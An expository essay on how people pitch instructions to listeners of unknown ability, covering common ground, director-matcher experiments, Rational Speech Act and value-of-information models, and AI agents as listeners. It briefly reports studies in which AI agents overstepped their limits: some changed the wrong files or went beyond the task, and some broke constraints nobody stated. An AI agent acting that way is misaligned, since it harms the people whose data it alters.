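# Giving instructions to a listener whose abilities the speaker does not know

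## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

A speaker giving an instruction has to guess what the listener understands, knows and can do, often with little evidence. The speaker then decides how much to say, and in what words, based on that guess. Psychologists and linguists have studied these guesses in human conversation since the 1960s. People now also make them about AI systems, whose abilities are uneven and change from one release to the next.

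A manager tells a new assistant to "clean up the customer list before Friday". The assistant may be a person in the first week of the job or an AI system with access to the company's files. The request is probably clear to the manager, who knows that a mailing goes out on Friday and that the last one bounced from several hundred dead addresses. The assistant has only that sentence to go on. The company may keep one list for invoices and another for the newsletter, and "customer" may or may not include someone who asked for a quote in 2021 and never bought anything. "Clean up" could mean merging duplicates, correcting addresses, or removing inactive customers. The assistant also doesn't know whether to delete records or only move them somewhere the manager can check them first.

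In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort such gaps into goal, context and constraints. The customer list has one of each: what "clean" means, which records count, and whether the assistant may delete. They gave AI agents 48 computer tasks, first with everything spelled out and then with some of the information vague or missing. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, though some agents had stopped to ask and the test supplied no answer. When the context was unclear, agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per run and did no better. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The drop in compliance calls for caution, because the scoring held agents to rules that nobody had told them. Still, it fits the manager's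 worst case fairly well, in which the list comes back on Thursday looking finished but missing two thousand people.

### Words, knowledge and capability

The manager may be unsure whether the assistant understands the words. "Dedupe the export" is a familiar phrase in some offices but not in others. The assistant may also understand every word but lack background knowledge, such as that the two entries for Anna Müller refer to different women, or that the company must keep seven years of invoices. Or it may understand the request and know the business but be unable to do the work, because it cannot write a script to compare 40,000 records. Capability means what a listener can carry out, as distinct from what it understands or knows.

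These causes are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Rewording helps with unfamiliar words, and a few facts help with missing background. If the assistant cannot do the work, a longer explanation may not help, and the manager has to change the job, the tools, or the assistant. Any of these causes can produce the same bad list, which is often all the manager sees.

Most laboratory work concerns words and knowledge. Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, describe their field's central idea as speakers building "their beliefs about others' knowledge" into what they say. The listener's ability to carry out an instruction rarely comes up, because in many of these experiments the listener only has to pick out a card.

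### Too little detail and too much

The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers say as much as the occasion requires and no more. *Changing ideas about reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) summarizes this as trying "to be informative, but not too informative". An instruction can fail by giving too little information or too much.

Too little detail risks a wrong result. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this on AI agents doing software maintenance, much of it clean-up: deleting stale branches, clearing caches, removing old files. They kept each task the same and changed only the instruction, making the action less clear, or the target ("the old one", where several things would fit), or moving the job to a place where a mistake would spread. No human approved the individual steps. Between 55.8 and 67.8 percent of runs, depending on the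 agent, changed the wrong thing or went further than the job needed. (The paper's findings give this as a share of the runs in which the agent acted, its abstract as a share of all runs. If the findings are right, the overall rate is somewhat lower.)

Too much detail takes the manager time to write and the assistant time to read, and it can also tie a capable assistant to a worse method than their own. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to sort the sheet by surname, go down it row by row, and delete the second of any two neighbouring rows that match. An assistant who could have written a matching script in ten minutes now spends a day scrolling and misses any duplicates that a misspelled surname has separated.

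Listeners also assume that a speaker includes a detail for a reason. *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) gives the example of telling someone to sit in the desk chair when the room has no other chair. The request sounds odd because "desk" suggests that there are other chairs to choose from. Similarly, a manager who asks the assistant to merge the duplicates "in the German records" may have meant Germany only as an example, but a sensible assistant will leave the French duplicates alone.

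Formal models quantify both problems, but there is little direct evidence that over-instruction makes results worse. The closest comes from *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people using AI agents for the first time. Participants generally did not know what to expect when they sent a prompt, and some believed they had to break a task into steps and have the agent do them one at a time. So uncertainty about the listener can lead people to spell everything out, but the study does not settle whether doing so made their results worse.

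### Common ground and related terms

Common ground is knowledge that the speaker and listener share and that each knows the other has. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, describe it as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, which people update from moment to moment. If a manager and an assistant both attended the meeting where the Friday mailing came up, and saw each other there, the mailing is common ground. If the assistant only read the minutes, both know about the mailing, but the manager does not know that the assistant knows.

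Taken strictly, the definition never ends, because the assistant must also know that the manager knows that the assistant knows, and so on. Horton and Gerrig point out that nobody can actually think this way. According to Clark and Murphy, people use shortcuts. They treat something as shared if both belong to a community in which everyone knows it, both were there when it happened, or it has already come up in their conversation. The manager has hardly any shared history with a new assistant, and mostly has to guess what anyone in that job would know.

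Audience design is shaping what one says to fit a particular listener. The manager can say "do the list, usual way" to a colleague of ten years, but a temp needs more detail. Clark and Murphy report an experiment showing that listeners expect speakers to make this adjustment. A man handed Stanford students a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then president, standing beside his budget director, David Stockman. When he said "You know who this man is, don't you?", students answered that it was Reagan. When he said "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", they took him to mean Stockman, and only two of 20 thought he meant Reagan. He said "this man" both times, and the students worked out which man he meant from what he seemed to expect them to know. An assistant who gets only one sentence about the customer list can likewise conclude that the manager thinks the rest is obvious.

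A partner model is a speaker's or listener's set of beliefs about what the other understands, knows and can do. Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023), in *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, use a narrower definition that centres on the partner's "communicative ability" but also includes "functional capabilities". They note that the model is supposed to guide both how people talk to a partner and which tasks they entrust to one. A partner model starts from past experience and stereotypes and changes with what the partner does. A manager whose last three temps could not write a spreadsheet formula will explain formulas to the fourth, at least until the fourth writes one. An egocentric error is speaking or interpreting as if the other person shared one's own knowledge. A manager makes this error by mentioning a mailing to an assistant and forgetting that the assistant has never heard of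 it.

An underspecified instruction is one that, even with the available context, leaves open which of several actions the speaker wants. According to *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), a request can be underspecified in one context and well specified in another. For example, the manager's sentence may leave nothing open to someone who cleaned the same list last quarter. The paper's own definition is stricter, because it requires the request and context together to determine a unique sequence of actions. Taken literally, almost no instruction meets that standard. The assistant can correct the addresses before or after merging the duplicates, and nobody minds which. The gaps that matter are those where the speaker would care which action the listener chose.

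Repair is how people notice and fix a failure of understanding. The assistant asks "the newsletter list?", the manager says "no, the billing one", and they carry on. Either person can start a repair, and according to one influential account, both try to keep their joint effort low.

A clarifying question is one the listener asks to find out what the speaker wants, such as "Should I delete inactive customers or archive them?" Horton and Gerrig give two examples that come from different mistakes. "Who is Jessica?" suggests that the speaker wrongly assumed Jessica was common ground, while "Which Jessica do you mean?" suggests that the listener knows her but the speaker's description was not specific enough to identify her.

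A listener can respond sensibly to a gap without asking about it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that write research reports, sorted responses into three kinds: asking, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed the gap. If an assistant takes the second approach and writes "I archived everyone inactive since 2022, tell me if that's wrong", the manager can still correct a mistake. If the assistant has deleted them without a backup, the manager will read the same note too late to undo the deletion.

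### The director-matcher task

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from director-matcher tasks, in which two people can talk but cannot see each other's materials, often because a screen separates them. Both have the same set of objects or pictures. The director knows which one is the target, or what order they should go in, and describes them so that the matcher can pick the right one or arrange the set. Experimenters often choose objects without ready names, such as tangrams (silhouettes made of simple geometric pieces), so that the director has to find a description that this particular matcher will follow. The experimenter counts words, turns and errors. Pairs may go through the same objects several times in different orders, which lets the experimenter see how the descriptions change.

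Whether the matcher can reply affects what an experiment can show. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) contrasted conversation with what they called the literary model of reference, in which the speaker alone controls the process and the listener takes in a description as if reading it. An experiment with a silent matcher imposes that model. If the matcher can interrupt, the recording shows how much the matcher contributes.

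Some versions hide an object from the matcher. *Audience design*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page, describes a 1996 experiment by Horton and Keysar in which the speaker had to describe a triangle while a smaller one was also in view. Sometimes both people could see the smaller triangle, and sometimes only the speaker could. If only the speaker can see it, "the big triangle" is an egocentric error, because "big" doesn't help a listener who sees one triangle.

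The task is especially useful because it has a right answer that the experimenter knows. The customer list may not have one, since the manager may never have thought about inactive customers until the assistant asks. The task also doesn't test the matcher's capability, because anyone who understands the description can move the card. Its results are good evidence about words and knowledge, but applying them to a listener who might understand perfectly and still fail at the work requires a further argument.

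### AI agents as listeners

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as files, browsers or code. A language model proposes an action, such as opening the customer file. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the action and shows the model the result. The model then proposes the next action, and this repeats until the model has nothing more to do. Leon Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents to document in the AI Agent Index. According to the index's *Further Details*, one trait they required was generality, which includes "handling under-specified instructions". They therefore treat coping with requests like the manager's as part of being an agent.

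It is hard to know how well a given agent will cope, partly because agents keep changing. Of those 30 agents, 24 came out or received major new agentic features in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents speed up its own research. In March, the agents completed without human help an estimated 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October an estimated 46 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A manager who tried an agent on the customer list in spring and gave up may have an outdated partner model by autumn. Ability also varies by task, and OpenAI's estimates were 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

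People cope with each other's uneven abilities because they have a fair idea of which abilities go together. That idea can mislead them about machines. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. It is strictly more capable than a model that can do only arithmetic, but it makes more mistakes in use if its owner is impressed and gives it all the mathematics. Their surveys, from the time of GPT-4, suggested that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them. Models have improved a great deal since, so the size of the effect today is unknown. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) makes the related proposal that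 people can generalise from fewer observations when a tool behaves as they already expected.

Even someone who knows which model an agent uses cannot be sure what the agent can do. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses each and found that the same change of harness could improve one model's success rate and reduce another's. A manager who has seen one product handle a customer list well cannot assume that another product built on the same model will also handle it well.

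## Formal models of how much to say and when to ask

### A short instruction or a full one

A manager who is unsure what an assistant can do must decide how much to write. Suppose one line about the customer list takes a minute to write and a full page takes ten. A skilled assistant, meaning one who can work out what the line leaves out, does the job properly from either. An unskilled assistant does it properly from the page but wastes 40 minutes if given only the line. The manager thinks the assistant is skilled with probability p.

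The page costs 10 minutes whoever reads it. The line costs 1 minute, plus 40 minutes times the chance that the assistant is unskilled. So the line is better when

$$1 + 40(1-p) < 10,$$

which means when p is above 0.775. A manager who is 70 percent sure of the assistant should therefore write the page. The line saves 9 minutes if the assistant is skilled and loses 31 if not, so "probably fine" isn't good enough.

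Now suppose an unskilled assistant notices the gap and asks nine times in ten, and each repair takes 12 minutes. Sending the line to an unskilled assistant then loses an average of 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 40 = 14.8 minutes instead of 40, and the threshold falls to about 0.39. The manager can now be brief even with someone who will probably need help, because a repair, though it takes longer than writing the page, is necessary only when the assistant turns out to need it.

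The case for brief instructions depends, however, on listeners knowing what they do not know, so that the assistants who ask are the ones who need to. If skilled assistants also asked half the time, about things they could have worked out, and each of those questions also took 12 minutes, the threshold would rise back to about 0.66 and most of the benefit would be lost.

All of this assumes that the page works. If the unskilled assistant lacks capability rather than background knowledge, the page may get the job done only half the time. The threshold for the line then drops from 0.775 to 0.55, even if nobody asks anything, because the page is less useful.

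### When the listener should ask

After reading the line, the assistant faces a similar decision about whether to guess or ask. It should ask when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the loss from asking. Suppose there are two readings, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes, and a question takes 3. Guessing the likelier reading has an expected loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, and the assistant should guess. Higher stakes can justify a question even when the doubt is this small. A 5 percent chance of deleting records that take two hours to restore is an expected loss of 6 minutes, so the assistant should ask.

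Decision theorists call the expected benefit of asking a question the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) turns it into a procedure for AI agents. For each question it might ask, the agent works out what it would do after each possible answer and averages how much better off it would be than if it acted now. It then subtracts a fixed penalty per question. If the best question's value is still above zero, the agent asks it. Otherwise, it acts.

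A question can be informative but useless. If the assistant is going to archive inactive customers whatever the manager says, asking why they left would reduce its uncertainty without changing the list. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) formally states that a question has no positive information value if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of what it does next.

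The burden of a question also includes the work of answering it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), messages carry no penalty up to a word budget, after which the penalty rises with length. This applies to both the agent's question and the user's reply. "Billing or newsletter?" therefore carries little or no penalty, while "Please describe your requirements for the list" may carry a larger one because the reply could be long, even though the question is also short.

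The simple rule assumes that the answer is always right. *CAPTURE* (2026) drops this assumption for a choice between two options where the answer is equally likely to be wrong whichever option is correct. The agent should then ask only if its chance of guessing wrong exceeds the cost of the question, measured as a fraction of the loss from a mistake, plus the chance of a wrong answer. In the example above, the question costs 3/30, or 0.1. If the manager's answers are wrong 8 percent of the time, the assistant needs more than 18 percent doubt to justify asking, so its 20 percent is just enough. If they are wrong 15 percent of the time, it needs more than 25 percent and should not ask. *CAPTURE* notes that this result is a theorem, not evidence about how accurate people's answers are. A manager who has never thought about inactive customers might well answer hastily.

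Asking and guessing are not the only options either:

- The assistant could look it up. If last quarter's file would settle the question and takes a minute to open, it beats a 3-minute question.
- The assistant could take a reversible step. If archiving instead of deleting cuts the cost of a mistake from 30 minutes to 5, a 20 percent doubt costs only 1 minute on average, and the question is no longer worth asking.
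- The assistant could state an assumption and go ahead, if the manager will see it in time.

Timing matters as well. A question about which records count can save a lot before the assistant has merged anything, but much less afterwards.

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested whether people follow a version of this rule. In their first experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as being a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The list was short or long, and the story either suggested that the customer almost certainly wanted one kind or gave no clue. When the list was long, participants were more likely to ask if they had no clue. When it was short, participants without a clue mostly listed everything.

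The researchers explain this with a model based on expected regret, which is how much worse the best available reply is, on average, than the reply the bartender would give with full information. A partial list of the right kind is worth 1 and one of the wrong kind 0. A full list always helps but carries a penalty for the effort of reciting it, which they estimated at 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one. With a long list and no clue, the best reply is the full list, with a regret of 0.32. With a long list and a good clue, a partial list is better, and the regret is about 0.17, the estimated chance that the clue misleads. With a short list, the regret is 0.11 with or without a good clue. The probability of asking rises smoothly with regret.

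The second experiment used instructions, and its results fit the rule less closely. Participants imagined a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They were much more inclined to ask with two cabinets than with one, but no more inclined with three than with two, although a guess among three is more likely to be wrong. Raising the stakes (breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, say) also increased asking, but by less. So people seem to notice whether there is a doubt before they weigh how large it is. Because the situations were imagined, participants did not have to wait for an answer or risk looking incompetent in front of a boss, and Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary how burdensome asking would be.

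### The Rational Speech Act model

So far the chance of a misunderstanding has simply been a number. The Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman proposed in 2012, derives it from the words and the situation. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who takes a word at face value and considers everything it is true of equally likely. The speaker chooses words by how well they would work on that listener:

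$$P_S(u \mid o) \propto \exp\{\alpha \log P_{L_0}(o \mid u) - \mathrm{cost}(u)\}$$

Here u is an utterance, o is the object the speaker means, and $P_{L_0}(o \mid u)$ is the probability that the literal listener picks that object. The cost is the effort of saying the words, and α sets how consistently the speaker chooses the best utterance.

Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, illustrate this with three pins: a big blue one, a big red one and a small blue one. The speaker means the small blue pin and can say one adjective. The literal listener always picks the right pin after hearing "small", which fits only that pin, but does so half the time after hearing "blue", which fits two. With α at 1 and no costs, the speaker says "small" two times in three and "blue" one time in three.

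A real listener can reason about that speaker. Hearing "blue", the listener considers that someone who meant the small pin would probably have said "small", while someone who meant the big blue pin had no better word. The listener therefore assigns a probability of 0.6 to the big blue pin and 0.4 to the small one, although "blue" is equally true of both. The assistant who wonders why the manager wrote "in the German records" is reasoning in the same way.

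In this basic version, an unnecessary word brings a penalty and no benefit. Yet people often say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would do. Degen and colleagues explain the habit by letting words fit objects to a degree instead of being simply true or false. Suppose "small" fits the small pin to degree 0.8 and each of the big ones to degree 0.2, because people disagree about what counts as small. Suppose also that "blue" fits blue things at 0.99 and red things at 0.01. The literal listener then picks the right pin 67 percent of the time after hearing "small" and 80 percent of the time after hearing "small blue". Adding "blue" therefore helps when the listener may understand "small" differently from the speaker.

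### A speaker who does not know what the listener sees

Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, extended the model to a speaker who knows that the listener may see something the speaker cannot. In their version of the director-matcher task, curtains hide part of the display from the director only. The director can see one square, but there might be another behind a curtain. The utility of a description is then an average over what might be there:

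$$U_{\mathrm{asym}}(u; o, C) = \sum_{o_h} P(o_h) \log P_{L_0}(o \mid u, C \cup o_h) - \mathrm{cost}(u)$$

C is the set of objects both people can see, and $o_h$ is a possible hidden object. An egocentric speaker leaves out the hidden objects and uses only $\log P_{L_0}(o \mid u, C) - \mathrm{cost}(u)$. Real speakers may fall somewhere in between, so the model mixes the two, with a weight w on the listener's view:

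$$U_{\mathrm{mix}} = w\,U_{\mathrm{asym}} + (1-w)\,U_{\mathrm{ego}}$$

Suppose one hidden object is equally likely to have any of four shapes and any of four colours. It is a square one time in four and a blue square one time in sixteen, so saying "the blue square" instead of "the square" scores about 0.13 higher in the first formula and no higher in the egocentric one. If the extra word lowers the score by 0.05, a speaker includes it when the weight w is above about 0.38.

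Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people don't always give full weight to the other person's view (w = 1) because considering it takes mental effort. They penalized that effort in proportion to w and looked for the weight that best balanced accuracy against effort. With the penalty set at 0.1, the best weight was 0.33 for speakers and 0.55 for listeners. It can therefore be sensible to partly neglect the other person's view, though this will still look like egocentric error to someone who picks up the wrong object as a result.

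In the simulation, the speaker switched from "the square" to "the blue square" at a weight of 0.235 and to "the blue checked square" at 0.325. The speaker then had nothing left to add, and more effort would not have helped, so the optimum was 0.33, just past the last switch. A different set of objects and words would give a different optimum, so the exact figures matter less than the idea.

The best weight for one person also depends on the other. If the speaker were certain that the listener would ignore anything behind the curtains, "the square" would always be enough. And when a simulated listener kept hearing descriptions that were shorter than expected, the listener's own best weight rose, because the speaker was evidently not making the effort. (Their second experiment looked for this adjustment in people.)

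In their first experiment, Hawkins and colleagues found that speakers used more words when curtains hid part of the display. A model that gave full weight to what speakers couldn't see (w = 1) did far better than one that gave it no weight (w = 0), and also better than the mixture. The experiment therefore supports the idea that speakers allow for what they can't see, but gives no evidence that they limit this to save effort. The researchers think the task may have been too easy for such a limit to show.

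### Why people trust a weak partner's words less and explain more

Speakers are also unsure how well a listener understands the words. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, start from a puzzle about partners who seem weak in the language, such as learners and small children. People rely less on such a partner's words and more on what the partner probably meant. Yet the same impression of weakness leads them to give fuller descriptions and pronounce words more clearly when they speak to that partner.

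Their partner model has three parts:

- **Identity** covers things such as age and dialect, which set what the partner is likely to mean and in which words. "Bonnet" is part of a car to a British speaker and a hat to an American one.
- **Fidelity** is how reliably words and meanings match up for this partner, in both speaking and understanding.
- **Knowledge** is how closely the partner's messages keep to what a knowledgeable person of that kind would mean.

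A listener combines how likely the partner would be to use these words for a given meaning, which depends on identity and fidelity, with how likely the partner was to mean it in the first place, which depends on identity and knowledge. Their example "the mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle receives the daughter, but the speaker may have dropped a "to". In one of their illustrations, the words favour one reading over another by about 70 to 1 when fidelity is high (0.92) and by only about 4 to 1 when it is low (0.18). If mothers give candles to daughters ten times as often as the reverse, the literal reading is still favoured 7 to 1 with the high-fidelity partner. The sensible reading is favoured 10 to 4 with the low-fidelity partner, because that partner's words are weaker evidence of the intended meaning.

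When fidelity is low, the listener relies less on each phrase, so the speaker needs to supply more of them. If one descriptive phrase shifts a high-fidelity listener's odds by a factor of 70 and a low-fidelity listener's by a factor of 4, the speaker needs about three phrases to shift the second listener as far as one phrase shifts the first, since 4 × 4 × 4 is 64.

When fidelity is very low, though, another phrase adds almost nothing, so the speaker's best choice is again the shortest description. Wu and Cai therefore predict that speakers will explain more and then less as the listener seems weaker, while discounting keeps growing until only prior expectations are left. Nobody has yet tested the predicted decrease in explanation, or a second prediction that learning to discount someone's words should lead people to explain more when talking to that person. The second prediction assumes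 a single fidelity for both speaking and understanding, which Wu and Cai concede is most doubtful for machines, since they may write fluently and still misunderstand.

Splitting competence into fidelity and knowledge also lets Wu and Cai distinguish partners they would otherwise have to place on a single scale. People tend to assume that an adult learner has normal knowledge but lower fidelity, and that a small child has less of both. Wu and Cai describe language models as the opposite of adult learners, with nearly flawless wording but doubtful content. They expect this profile to become outdated quickly, and to reverse if people come to believe that a model knows more than they do.

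This model has no parameter for task capability. An assistant could score perfectly on fidelity and knowledge and still be unable to do the work, and a speaker who followed the model would have no reason to expect this. The Rational Speech Act models above also omit task capability.

### Does a more capable listener deserve more effort?

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, come closer to capability. They model a person writing prompts for a generative AI system. The quality of the result is

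$$Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x},$$

where θ is how well the system turns prompts into good output, s is the user's skill at writing them, and x is the effort the user puts in. Quality approaches 1 but never reaches it, and each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. If a unit of effort costs k, the user does best with

$$x^* = \frac{\ln(\theta s/k)}{\theta s},$$

provided that θs is greater than k. Below that, writing a prompt isn't worth the trouble at all.

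The paper states that the best effort rises as the system gets better. According to its own formula, this holds only while θs is below e times k, where e is about 2.718. Beyond that point, effort falls. With k at 0.1 the turning point comes at a θs of about 0.27, where the best effort is 3.68. The pattern on either side is easy to check:

| θs | Best effort | Resulting quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.47 | 0.50 |
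| 0.5 | 3.22 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

A better system gives users a reason to put in more effort, because each unit of effort goes further. But it also lets them get close to the maximum with less effort, and eventually this second effect outweighs the first. The paper's appendix justifies one step by assuming that k is close to zero. Under that assumption, nearly every user is past the point where the second effect outweighs the first, so over most of the range the formula implies the opposite of what the paper claims.

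This problem is in the theory, not the accompanying experiment, in which people with a better image generator wrote longer prompts. That finding fits the formula only if people using the older generator were still below the turning point, which would mean that prompting took fairly high effort relative to what they got from it.

Despite the error, the formula is useful. In both it and Wu and Cai's model, the speaker puts the most effort into a listener of middling ability, because a strong listener needs little explanation and a very weak one can't use it. "Explain more to weaker listeners" and "put more into better tools" are therefore each right over part of the range, and a speaker who doesn't know the listener's ability can't tell which advice to follow.

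Jahani and colleagues assume that the user knows θ. If the user instead thinks a θs of 0.2 and a θs of 1 are equally likely, the best effort is about 2.53, much closer to the best effort for the strong system (2.30) than for the weak one (3.47). The formula still doesn't specify what to put in the prompt, and θ doesn't distinguish a system that misunderstood the request from one that understood it but couldn't carry it out.

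### Saying what to do or saying what is wanted

The manager can write "delete the Hartmann entry" or explain that every bounced email costs the company money. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, call the first kind of message an instruction and the second a description. Their model is related to the Rational Speech Act model, but its speaker tries to improve what the listener does, not just what the listener believes.

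In one model, a speaker advises a listener who is picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's colour and texture determine how good it is to eat, and only the speaker knows the value of each feature. The speaker can give an instruction, which names a mushroom to pick, or a description, which gives the value of a feature, such as "blue is −2". If the named mushroom isn't in the next patch, the instruction doesn't help and the listener picks at random. A description applies wherever the feature appears.

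Which is better depends on how many choices the listener will make before hearing from the speaker again. Sumers and colleagues call this number the horizon, H, and treat it as a measure of the listener's autonomy. The value of a message is

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\mathrm{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\mathrm{future}}.$$

Suppose the instruction "delete the Hartmann entry" is worth 10 for the present choice and 2 for each later one, while the description, the remark about bounced emails, is worth 6 for every choice. For a single choice, the instruction is worth more, 10 to 6. At a horizon of two choices, both average 6 per choice. At a horizon of four, the description is worth more, averaging 6 per choice to the instruction's 4.

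In their simulations, a speaker with a short horizon steered the listener towards the spotted red mushroom, the best one in the current patch. With a longer horizon, the speaker warned against blue mushrooms, and with an even longer one, described green mushrooms, which were absent from the current patch but mattered most for future patches. Even at a horizon of 1, instructions had only a small advantage over descriptions, because each patch held just three mushrooms and a description could often single out the best one. The advantage grew when patches held more mushrooms.

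People behaved much as the model predicts. Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants advise a series of tourists, each of whom would visit one visible patch and then zero, one or three unknown ones. Participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions when the tourist would also visit unknown ones. Under the model, a speaker who cares only about results should sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying a feature is worth 2 when it is worth 1, but participants regularly chose the true description even when exaggerating would have led to better picks.

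A listener can also use the kind of message to infer how widely the speaker meant it to apply. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking about the present case, so the listener shouldn't generalize much from it, whereas a description suggests that the speaker meant it to apply more widely. A simulated listener who interpreted participants' messages this way earned an average of 0.94 per choice in future patches, against 0.79 for one who took each message literally. Similarly, an assistant who hears only "delete the Hartmann entry" shouldn't conclude that the manager wants every German company deleted.

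The listener in the study had an easy job. The speaker sent one message, both sides agreed on what the words meant, and each choice was a single pick with no planning. A description leaves the listener to work out what to do, which the listener in this model can always do. But a manager might explain clearly why bounced emails matter and still get a bad list from an assistant who can't turn that explanation into steps. So a long horizon favours descriptions only if the listener can act on them, and the manager may not know that either.

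## Experiments on how speakers adjust to a listener they are unsure of

A speaker who doesn't know what the listener can follow may add a detail that turns out to be unnecessary, or choose words that almost anyone would understand. Experimenters have looked for these adjustments by giving speakers a reason for doubt, such as a display they can only partly see or a partner who has just walked in. They then compare what speakers say with and without that reason.

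### Objects that only the listener can see

Hawkins and colleagues made speakers unsure of what their listener could see. Pairs of people worked online, and both members saw a grid of nine squares containing a few objects, which varied in shape, colour and texture, with four options for each. One person typed a description of a target, and the other had to click on it. On half of the trials, curtains hid two of the squares from the speaker only. On half of the trials with curtains and half of those without, another visible object had the same shape as the target and differed from it only in colour or texture. Each pair did 24 trials, six of each combination. The researchers recruited 102 pairs and analysed 83, after excluding games that disconnected and games that failed criteria registered beforehand, such as the requirement that players be native speakers of English.

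A visible rival alone made descriptions 0.56 words longer on average, while curtains alone made them 1.25 words longer, so speakers added more words for an object that might exist than for one they could see. A speaker who can see the rival knows how it differs from the target and can distinguish the two with one adjective. A hidden object might share the target's shape and colour, or its shape and texture, so a careful speaker mentions all three. The words people added fit this explanation. They nearly always named the shape, with or without curtains, but curtains made them somewhat more likely to add the colour and much more likely to add the texture, which they tended to leave out when they could see the whole grid.

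Of the experiments in this section, this is the cleanest test of how people adjust to a gap in their own knowledge that they know about but cannot fill. In many studies of perspective-taking, the speaker has private knowledge, such as a small triangle only they can see, and may do badly because that knowledge is hard to ignore. Here the speakers had no private knowledge, since the listener could see everything they could. The same people described targets with and without curtains, so the difference cannot come from some speakers being more talkative than others. Nor did speakers learn to add detail from the listener's mistakes, because no hidden object ever had the target's shape, and "the star" would have been enough whenever there was no visible rival.

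That last feature also means the extra words on those trials did no good. Listeners chose the wrong object on 2.5 percent of trials, with no reliable difference between conditions. The experiment shows that people hedge, but it can't show whether they hedge by the right amount, and Hawkins and colleagues don't claim it does. They point out that speakers couldn't know what sort of objects tended to be behind the curtains. The extra words also suggest, in line with the model behind the experiment, that speakers didn't entirely trust listeners to ignore whatever the curtains hid.

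### Clues about who the listener is

Speakers are often unsure of a listener because of something about the person, such as an accent. Kutlak, van Deemter and Mellish (2016), in *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience*, describe a 1968 experiment in which a researcher named Kingsbury stopped pedestrians in Boston and asked for directions to Jordan-Marsh, a department store. He asked a third of them in the local dialect, a third in the same dialect but beginning with "I'm from out of town," and the rest in the dialect of rural Missouri, where he came from, without that remark. The second and third groups gave longer and more detailed directions than the first, who had reason to take him for a local.

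An accent is weaker evidence than a plain statement, because a man from Missouri might have lived in Boston for twenty years. The pedestrians still acted on it. If he knew the city, he would have spent a few seconds listening to directions he didn't need, whereas wrongly assuming he knew it could have sent him to the wrong end of town.

Speakers who doubt a listener's command of the language adjust in more than one way. Wu and Cai report, from a 2023 study by Tal and colleagues, that people use fuller expressions instead of pronouns more often for younger children than for older ones, and more often for adults learning the language than for native speakers. They also cite a 2021 study by Cai and colleagues, in which speakers reused the expressions of a child or a non-native adult more than those of a native adult. A fuller expression helps a listener who might lose track of who "she" is,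 while reusing a word avoids the risk that the listener doesn't know the speaker's own word. A child who has just said "pail" knows that word but may not know "bucket". Reusing a word needn't make the sentence longer, so an experimenter who only counts words will miss it.

Word counts can also overstate how much speakers adjust in advance. Bortfeld and Brennan found in 1997 that pairs made up of a native and a non-native speaker used nearly twice as many words as pairs of native speakers. But that total can include the listener's questions, the answers, and second attempts after a first description failed, so some of the difference may come from repairing misunderstandings.

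A category such as "child" or "foreigner" is a crude guide to any one person, and speakers who know the listener can do better. *Adapting to a listener with incomplete lexical semantics* (Srinivas, Landau and Wilson, 2017) describes a study by Ferrara and colleagues in which parents told their three- and four-year-olds where things were in simple pictures. The parents avoided "left" and "right", which children learn late and which many of these children did not reliably understand, but they used "above", "below" and many other spatial words much as adults do with each other. They could leave out just the two words that were likely to fail, rather than simplify their language in general, because they had spent years finding out what their children understood.

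### Finding out by talking

In *References in conversation between experts and novices* (1987), Isaacs and Clark paired people who did or did not know New York City and had them arrange postcards of its landmarks, with one person directing and the other finding the cards. Each partner had to work out from the conversation how well the other knew the city, and they did so almost immediately. According to Wu and Cai's summary, directors used bare place names once they believed their partner was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions otherwise.

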